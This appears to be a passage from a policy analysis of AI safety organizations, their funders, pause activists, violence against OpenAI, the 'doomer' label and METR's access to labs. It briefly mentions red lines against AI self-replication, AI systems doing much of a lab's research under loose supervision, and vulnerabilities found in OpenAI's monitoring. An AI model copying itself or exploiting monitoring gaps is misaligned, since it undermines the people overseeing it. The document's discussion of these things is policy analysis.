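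Chief executives have power over their labs, but they are parties to any bargain. They also cannot settle it among themselves, because competition law may treat an agreement to slow down as collusion. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed the statement. The labs need a government to permit the agreement and someone independent to check it, and the statement gave neither job to its signatories or organizers.

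The statement could still help whoever does negotiate. Lab executives often warn officials that slowing down would drive away talented staff or hand the lead to competitors. An evaluator or legislator can now reply that many senior researchers at those competitors want the option to slow down too.

### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it about $10 million in its first two years, and Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX gave it $6.5 million before collapsing. Critics who pointed to METR's connections to effective altruism could therefore attack the center for the same kind of connections.

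The Center succeeded in persuading the heads of three rival labs to sign a one-sentence statement. As the Center intended, the statement opened up discussion and showed how many experts took severe risks seriously. About a week later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first international summit on AI safety. The statement probably reinforced his plans more than it prompted them, because he had already discussed extreme risks with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the week before it came out.

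The Center also lobbies through a separate political arm, which backed SB 1047 in California and has asked Congress to fund the government's work on AI standards. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 about 15 months after Altman signed the Center's statement. The statement endorsed no law, so Altman had not broken a promise, but his signature also gave the Center no leverage over him when it sought support for a specific bill.

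Hendrycks has close ties to parts of the industry. He has advised xAI and the data company Scale AI for token pay, and the Center for AI Safety has built tests of AI systems with Scale. One measures whether AI agents can complete paid projects such as video game development and architecture, and the Center reported in late 2025 that the best agent could automate only 2.5 percent of them. That number is now out of date, but publishing it was a good sign, because it supported the view that AI was overhyped.

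The Center's position also differs from that of pause activists. In 2025, Hendrycks wrote a strategy for superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale. The three considered a moratorium but preferred deterrence, in which a country that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Defense officials are used to arguments like this, but a plan that relies on nuclear powers sabotaging each other is moderate only compared with a ban.

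These connections make the Center a plausible host for talks between labs about shared principles. It is less suited to judging whether a lab has kept its commitments, because OpenAI, Anthropic and critics of xAI could object to an arbiter whose director has advised xAI.

### The Future of Life Institute

FLI is older, richer and harder for labs to accept. Its founders in 2014 included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Musk gave $10 million for its research grants in 2015. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

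With that much money, FLI doesn't need funding from Coefficient Giving or the labs, so it can campaign against companies without risking its next grant, which few of the other candidates can do. In February 2026, FLI began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. It also funds other groups, including Encode.

FLI once had better relations with labs. In 2017 it organized a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced a set of AI principles. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that lab leaders agreed to them, as did researchers skeptical of existential risk, such as Yann LeCun. Victoria Krakovna, another of FLI's founders, works at Google DeepMind and signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

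The institute can still attract a very wide range of people. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, as signatories of the superintelligence statement. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did evangelical leaders, Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. By 2026, the statement had more than 134,000 signatures.

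FLI's coalition is broad partly because signatories such as admirals and actors have no AI models that a prohibition would delay. They can also support it for different reasons, such as jobs, national security or religious belief. The same prohibition would stop several labs from pursuing their main goal, so officials can learn about public unease from the coalition's breadth, but little about what a lab might accept.

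FLI uses moderate methods (publishing, lobbying and collecting signatures), but its best-known demands are not moderate. More than two years after the pause letter, The Decoder still introduced FLI's 2025 statement as the work of "the AI pause group". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, said the 2025 statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the statement uses the word "prohibition". It also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or how much public support would be enough, so a lab could not tell what it would have to do to satisfy FLI.

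Tegmark's rhetoric also makes compromise harder. He said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll FLI released found that 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development, which is a different question. It also found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. An official who checked the numbers might trust FLI less, even though the real result was strong enough to cite.

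FLI's reported link to Elon Musk, who runs a competitor of OpenAI, would also give OpenAI an easy excuse to reject FLI as a go-between, whether or not Musk has any say in FLI's work. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, describes him as an adviser to FLI. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed FLI and other nonprofits during its court battle with him.

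FLI has done better with smaller requests. It grades companies on their safety practices, and in December 2025 it announced that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time. This mild form of disclosure shows that labs will deal with FLI when they fear a bad grade. In March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. FLI may therefore be a useful intermediary with Republican state officials on child safety but remain a poor one for negotiations over training runs.

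### Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. In November 2023, eight months after the pause letter, countries at Sunak's summit commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI and chose him to lead it. Signing a demand for a halt evidently doesn't disqualify a scientist of his standing, even though such a demand has defined FLI for years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and his reputation, unlike FLI's, doesn't depend on campaigning.

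About 100 experts worked on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States and China both took part. Yoshua Bengio and the other writers kept control of the contents, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

A government can endorse such a report without agreeing to do anything. Where experts disagree, the report describes the disagreement without resolving it. The first edition noted that some experts considered a loss of human control over AI implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Ministers could cite that passage whether they wanted strict rules or none.

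The drawback is that the report asks for no commitments, so no one can be accused of breaking one. It gives officials a common set of facts, which is valuable if they are already negotiating, but it does not set out what they should offer and cannot make a lab delay a model. Less than two weeks after the first edition was published, governments met in Paris for another AI summit, which focused much more on opportunities than on safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's final declaration.

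Neutrality did not guarantee acceptance for long, either. Time reported that the United States declined to back the report's second edition in February 2026. The report had not become more demanding, but American politics had changed, and avoiding recommendations was not enough to win over an administration that disliked the whole exercise. Bengio might have lost little by adding a chapter of policy options, though other governments could then have withdrawn too.

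The European Union gave him a stronger mandate as chair of the group that drafted the code of practice's measures for reducing severe risks from the most capable models. The code has more force than an expert statement because it explains how companies can comply with duties in the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet those duties. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests it found this part easier to accept than the chapters on transparency and copyright.

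Bengio still had no power over labs. He could propose clauses, but the Commission controlled the process and companies lobbied over each draft. His contribution, like Anderljung's, is hard to separate from that of the other chairs. Yet this is the clearest case of a signatory moving from a general warning to rules that labs agreed to follow. He was able to do this because a government body gave him a defined task and had the power to enforce the underlying law.

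In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own. Such a system would estimate how likely an AI agent's next action was to cause harm, and could block the action if the risk was too high. LawZero began with about $30 million from donors including FLI, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

If LawZero's approach worked, Bengio could offer labs a safeguard as well as warn them about risks. For now, LawZero complicates his role as a neutral convener, because it gives him a technical solution to promote and its funders include an organization that wants superintelligence prohibited. He does not profit from LawZero, and nobody has shown that it affected the international report, but a skeptical government could ask him to step back from one of the two roles.

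### Talks with Chinese scientists

American opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. When Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that an agreement could begin with just those two countries. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, to prepare for such an agreement. A nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum runs the dialogues.

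Diplomats call such meetings track two talks. The participants do not represent their governments, so they can discuss compromises without committing anyone to them, then explain them to officials at home. The Chinese participants are well placed to brief officials. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, received a personal letter of praise from President Xi Jinping in 2024, and Xue Lan heads a national expert committee on AI governance. Two other participants, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

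At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should substantially assist in building weapons of mass destruction. The organizers say participants also discussed the red lines with senior Chinese officials.

That July, China's Communist Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The timing suggests the scientists may have helped officials take the subject seriously, but the party had been discussing AI risks for years and did not credit the dialogues. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have written the red lines into a binding rule, so the documented effects are an agreed text and some access to officials.

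The first red line has since become harder to apply. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. Whether that counts as explicit human approval depends on how closely someone at Anthropic checks the work. The scientists who agreed on the red line have no right to inspect that work, and their Chinese colleagues have even less chance of seeing what happens inside an American lab. An evaluator such as METR could investigate, but its contract is with Anthropic, and nobody has asked it to report to the dialogues.

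## How pause activists and the "doomer" label affect moderates

Yoshua Bengio signed a call for a pause and still got a drafting role from the European Union, but most moderates don't have his reputation to protect them. An official who sees AI safety as a single movement may trust an evaluator less because of a protest outside a lab, even if the evaluator had nothing to do with it. The same protest could help the evaluator by making its requests look mild in comparison.

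### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that inspired the group's name. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes PauseAI as a network of local organizations that want a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, block doors or trespass, and it counts property damage as violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

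PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist. It also wants a pause, and it both lobbies members of Congress and holds street protests. Elmore says her group vets volunteers and tightly controls its message. Felix De Simone, its organizing director, says anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions may join, whatever their concerns about AI.

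Stop AI began in 2024, after Elmore expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. In February 2025, police arrested Reichstadter and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI is also hostile to moderates. One of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference to insult the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and another shouted at an event with Bengio.

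| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A temporary pause in training the most powerful systems | The same | An end to the development of the most advanced AI |
| Methods | Protests, petitions, public education | Protests, meetings with members of Congress | Protests and civil disobedience at labs |
| Illegal but nonviolent action | Forbidden | Forbidden | Accepted |

PauseAI is therefore radical in its demand and moderate in its methods, while Stop AI is radical in both. PauseAI's approach has brought it some political access. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports an open letter signed by 63 British politicians and a conference in the European Parliament. Signing a letter is a small commitment for a politician, but it shows that some officials will put their names beside a pause activist's.

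### Threats, an attack and the police

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had warned the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Earlier that week, he had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, and talked of abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and alerted the authorities and AI companies. He was still missing in April 2026.

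PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. Transformer points out that PauseAI organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024, which people could cite to link the two groups.

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set the date of his preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health.

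The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, although moderators warned him about one. The statement adds that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes a message he wrote in December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

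Stop AI's denial was harder to maintain. On the day of the attack, the group said that as far as it knew, nobody who had ever been associated with it was involved, according to Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Four days later, it wrote that the suspect had once joined its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. A moderator answered with a firm yes, which ended his activity there. Joining an open forum is a very weak tie, but critics can use the corrected denial against the group.

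All the groups condemned the violence. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Some commentators blamed the movement anyway. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI answers that frightened people are more dangerous alone, with no one to restrain them or give them something peaceful to do. Kirchner's case partly supports both sides, because fear of extinction drew him to Stop AI's cause and his fellow members raised the alarm.

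The attack gave law enforcement a reason to watch the movement more closely. The AI Daily Brief reports that prosecutors said they could treat the attack as domestic terrorism. In May, Wired obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from federal agencies and fusion centers, where federal, state and local authorities share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* describes the documents as evidence that the police have turned their attention to "anti-technology extremists".

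The monitoring also covered lawful protests. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages show the FBI and DHS have a*, fusion centers watched protests against data centers and the "Tesla Takedown" demonstrations against Elon Musk. Those demonstrations spread in early 2025, so the attack on Altman's home cannot have prompted all of the monitoring. The centers also circulated an invitation to a lecture by Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism. He told Wired that such violence should not become an excuse to silence critics of AI.

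*You can't trust violence*, an essay by a safety advocate, predicted that violence would discredit the movement and lead to crackdowns. The documents suggest that protesters have some reason to worry about crackdowns. There is less sign of damage to moderates, at least at OpenAI, the lab under attack. OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* three months after the firebombing. Thirteen students occupied its Washington office for two hours on August 10 (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*), and a month later Altman promised to let in outside evaluators.

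### What two studies found about radical flanks

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about an activist group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied. Some read about peaceful marches, and others read about blocked traffic or destroyed property. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

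Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support was 73.2 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about moderate ones. In the animal rights experiment, which used a different scale, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01. Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve, a random person who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a random person who read about moderate ones about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if tactics had no effect.

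Participants seem to have judged the moderate group by comparing it with the radical one. After reading about a more extreme group, they rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified more with the moderates. A radical agenda had much less effect than radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, a radical group's demand to end all use of animals for food did not significantly change support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI, PauseAI's lawful protests for a halt would do little to increase support for METR, while Stop AI's blockades might increase it a little more.

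Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after a wave of protests in 2022 by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. The Fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in advertising the result. No comparable population missed the protests, so other news in the same weeks could account for some of the 3.3-point rise.

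Other researchers did not find the benefit. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* found no evidence that extreme tactics raised support for a more moderate climate group, and found that they reduced support for climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not the wider movement. Overall, the evidence supports a small benefit at best, and it's unclear when moderates can expect it.

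These studies all tested members of the public, who know little about most campaign groups. A lab executive deciding whether to admit METR has probably met its staff and read its reports, and so has less need to judge it by comparison with other groups. The experiments also showed people two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may favor a contrast effect. They add that a movement's opponents may deliberately tie its moderates to its radicals, which could cancel or reverse the benefit.

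Suppose, for illustration, that a protest raises support for a moderate group by 4 points among people who see it as separate from the protesters, and lowers support by 12 points among people who connect them. The group gains support overall as long as fewer than a quarter of its audience make the connection. Most of the public never will, but nearly everyone might in a government office where someone checks every visitor's donors.

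### Leicht's case against building a movement

Anton Leicht thinks it is almost impossible for moderates to avoid being connected with activists. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he accepted that vocal activists can help moderates whom people see as clearly distinct from them. He doubted that AI safety could achieve that separation, because the same funders and career programs that support policy organizations were also beginning to support movement-building. He wrote that senior officials were already watching where safety money went and readily dismissed much of the advice they could trace to the major donors.

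Leicht also worried that donor-funded organizing could discredit the public support moderates already had. When the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, senators believed the opposition was genuine. If donors had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have called it manufactured. He also expected a mass movement to be inflexible. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, but members who joined for one demand might see any change as a betrayal.

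Leicht wanted funders to distance themselves from movement-building. He preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or workers, and gave Encode as an example. But Encode and PauseAI both take money from the Future of Life Institute, so his own example has the kind of link he warned about. Encode still went on to sponsor SB 53 and win endorsements for its positions in Congress, so legislators evidently either didn't know about the shared funder or didn't care.

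The Center for AI Safety's experience is better evidence for Leicht's view. In 2025, it hired the podcast host John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then quickly parted with him after learning that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. A single appointment connected a moderate organization to talk of violence, although the Center limited the damage by acting fast.

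PauseAI's defenders reply that staying out of public view also has drawbacks. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, De Simone said that moderates should not trust the industry or let it set the narrative, a lesson he drew from climate campaigning. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, cited Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. Moderate groups working on the issue then made progress. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that by working behind the scenes, safety advocates left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populists and radicalized individuals to fill.

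PauseAI also denies that protest has to make labs hostile. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they cannot stop, and notes that the group's chief executive and many of its staff used to work in the field. This could help PauseAI recruit sympathetic employees, but it doesn't help moderates whose problem is that they look too close to PauseAI.

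In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a different case for working as a moderate. He argued that moderates spend much of their time trying to persuade lab employees, who know a lot about AI and will notice mistakes, while radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who usually can't check the details. He conceded that working with companies may make moderates too friendly to them, but thought the better-informed audience was a large advantage. His argument rests mostly on his own experience, and Redwood benefits if people accept it. Still, it helps explain why labs that dislike the movement keep inviting in some of its members, whose ability to find flaws in monitoring systems is useful whatever executives think of them.

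Leicht is right that critics will find the links between moderates and activists, but he seems to overestimate how many people will act on them. Activists also sometimes distance themselves from moderates, as Stop AI has done by attacking them.

### Three uses of "doomer"

The word "doomer" can describe someone's estimate of the risk. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) used it for the suspect, who had written about human extinction. In this sense it also covers Geoffrey Hinton, and arguably Altman and Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A category this broad doesn't indicate what a person wants to do. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* uses the word for rhetoric that it thinks can turn fear into threats. This criticism is about the effects of predictions, which can be dangerous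 to repeat even if they are true.

Other people use "doomer" to accuse someone of belonging to effective altruism, taking its donors' money, or spreading fear to help a company. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators, he was questioning its motives more than its forecasts. Donor records and contracts can show whether some of these accusations are true, but not whether AI is dangerous, since a researcher with a conflict of interest may still be right.

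A third meaning concerns political power. Critics who call METR "globalist" suggest that safety policy is a way to put AI under the control of a few governments, companies or international bodies. Sacks has said he worries more about Orwellian control of information than about machines taking over. The concern about control is a reasonable objection to a worldwide halt, which would require someone to monitor data centers and punish violators. It applies much less to METR, which cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

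Sacks has also disputed the forecasts. In August 2025, he wrote that doomers had been wrong to expect one lab's AI to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, because the leading models had stayed close together. The labs are still close, but METR's November finding that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research has weakened his argument against rapid self-improvement.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, fits none of these uses of "doomer" well. He is one of the best-known skeptics of the claim that current language models will lead to human-level AI, but he also signed the 2023 pause letter and told the Senate that AI needed a dedicated agency. A person can want strict rules because the technology is unreliable, without believing that it will soon become superintelligent. Moderates who ask for incident reports or audits could make this argument to officials who dismiss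 extinction risk, though it would not justify an indefinite pause.

### Who pays for the campaign against safety groups

Opponents of AI regulation are well funded. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Transformer, it aims to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who are not. Brockman thus funds opponents of AI regulation, while OpenAI itself pays for, hosts or assists outside safety work.

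Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to identify who was behind the attacks on AI safety that September. The attacks followed Amodei's essay on slowing down and a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, which had 173 million views when Johnston wrote. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sort them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned.

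Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. He concluded that the critics were running the kind of well-funded messaging campaign they accused safety groups of running.

Johnston documents well who posted the attacks, but his evidence about who organized them is weaker. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he could not tell how typical they were of people who criticize safety groups. Hundreds of people reacting independently to the same news would also produce a spike in posts after a famous resignation. Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Payment records or shared instructions would be much stronger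 evidence of coordination.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI demanded documents from in 2025, and he campaigns for the kind of scrutiny that Leading the Future's backers oppose. That is a reason to discount his interpretation somewhat, as with Bass's account of METR's donors. The facts about Leading the Future's funding and the White House's public statements don't depend on his analysis.

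### METR before and after the attacks

If the label kept moderates out of labs, METR should have lost access after September 2026. The dates show the reverse.

| Date in 2026 | Labs | US government |
|---|---|---|
| May | Four labs have let METR test internal models | |
| September 12 | Amodei names METR as a model evaluator; Altman promises similar access | |
| September 14–15 | Bass and the New York Post attack METR | |
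| September 29–30 | Six companies promise to use outside evaluators | Trump signs the accord; METR's president testifies to the Senate in writing |
| October 15 | Six METR employees start work inside Anthropic | The Super Intelligence Force holds its first official meeting, with Sacks as an outside participant |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces its agreement with METR | |

METR already had much of this access. In May, METR (2026) announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test their best internal models and review nonpublic information about how they control their agents. Amodei and Altman also made their promises before the attacks began, and breaking them within weeks would have been embarrassing. The label did not stop either lab from admitting METR, but it may still have had some effect, because nobody knows what terms METR would have gotten without it.

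OpenAI gave METR a narrower scope than METR wanted. The attacks might have made a narrow agreement easier to defend, but OpenAI has other reasons to limit access, including trade secrets, and no one has produced evidence that METR's reputation was one of them. Anthropic had probably chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before the attacks. The choice became public three days after the New York Post's article, which looks more suspicious than OpenAI's limits on METR, but a five-year plan worth billions of dollars must have taken longer than three days to negotiate.

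The "doomer" label may do more damage to organizations that labs don't need. METR offers labs skills and measurements that few others can. A small policy group with the same donors but no technical results could lose a meeting over the label, and such cases rarely leave a record.

### Officials disagree about the label

The White House has been less welcoming than the labs. Johnston reports that it reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump described fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". Within weeks, Trump signed an accord that commits companies to independent evaluation. He seems willing to accept some of what moderates ask for, as long as he doesn't have to accept them or their reasons. The named participants in the Super Intelligence Force include one of METR's critics but none of its staff.

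The administration is also divided. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes one observer who called an executive order on reviewing AI models a fairly major win for the administration's safety contingent and a significant loss for the wing around Sacks. Zak Kukoff, another commentator, suspected that people would remember this as the last administration to include both camps. An intermediary that Sacks rejects might still get a hearing elsewhere in the executive branch, but it would risk losing it whenever his side was winning.

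Congress has been more open. Painter's testimony came two weeks after the Post's article, and lawmakers from both parties worked on the FRONTIER Act with groups that share METR's concerns. State officials, including some Republicans, have gone further. Florida's governor turned to the Future of Life Institute for help with AI companions that harm children, even though the Institute funds PauseAI and had called for a ban on superintelligence. The "doomer" label seems to matter less to officials when a group offers help with a problem they already want to solve.

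Police and prosecutors look for threats, so they focus mainly on protesters. This might affect moderates indirectly, for example if a source at a lab becomes afraid to be seen with anyone from the movement.

### What moderates can change

Renaming an organization can help with people who react to a word in its name, but it does little against determined critics who read tax filings, and it will make them more suspicious if it looks like an attempt to hide something. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and Bass easily traced its money ten months later. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes, but both institutes already had official backing.

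Funding rules work better when they address the accusation critics are making. METR takes no money from labs, and Encode refuses money from lab executives. These rules guard against dependence on the companies, but they don't address officials' objections to effective altruist donors or to a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. An organization could address more of the criticism by publishing every large gift and limiting the share of its budget that any one donor supplies. With a 20 percent cap, it would need at least five donors, and losing one would still leave it with at least four-fifths of its income. The cap would fail if all five donors took advice from the same people.

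Funders could also support either pause activists or moderates, but not both, as Leicht recommends. The Future of Life Institute would then have to choose between PauseAI and Encode. If Encode were subpoenaed again, it could say that it no longer shared this funder with PauseAI. But whichever group lost the grant would be weaker, and critics could still write about old friendships and former jobs. Encode has done well despite the connection, so the benefit looks too small to justify a large loss of money.

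Technical work has the best record with labs. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring that the company later said it had patched, and OpenAI could use those findings whatever it thought of either group. The effect on officials is less certain. An official who suspects METR's donors can dismiss its estimate of Anthropic's pace, especially when Anthropic has redacted the evidence. Publishing methods that a skeptical outsider can repeat would help, as would confirmation from an evaluator with different donors.

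Conservative allies can help most with legislation. In mid-2025, just after the Texas legislature finished its session, Republican state senator Angela Paxton learned that Congress might impose a moratorium on state AI laws. She told Transformer that the moratorium would undo a new Texas law protecting children, and that lawmakers would not be back for two years. Opponents could hardly dismiss her as a doomer or an effective altruist. Leicht credits Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn with channeling the public opposition that defeated the moratorium, and considers PauseAI's contribution tiny by comparison.

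These allies have their own priorities, such as child safety, jobs, religious objections to transhumanism, and distrust of Silicon Valley. They may not fight for rules on catastrophic risk, as Leicht expected of unions and parents' groups. They can also be hard to reconcile with the labs, since a senator who believes the companies are corrupting children has little reason to endorse a voluntary agreement with them. A moderate organization that relies on these allies gains votes against bad bills, but they may have no interest in the technical concession it wants from a lab.
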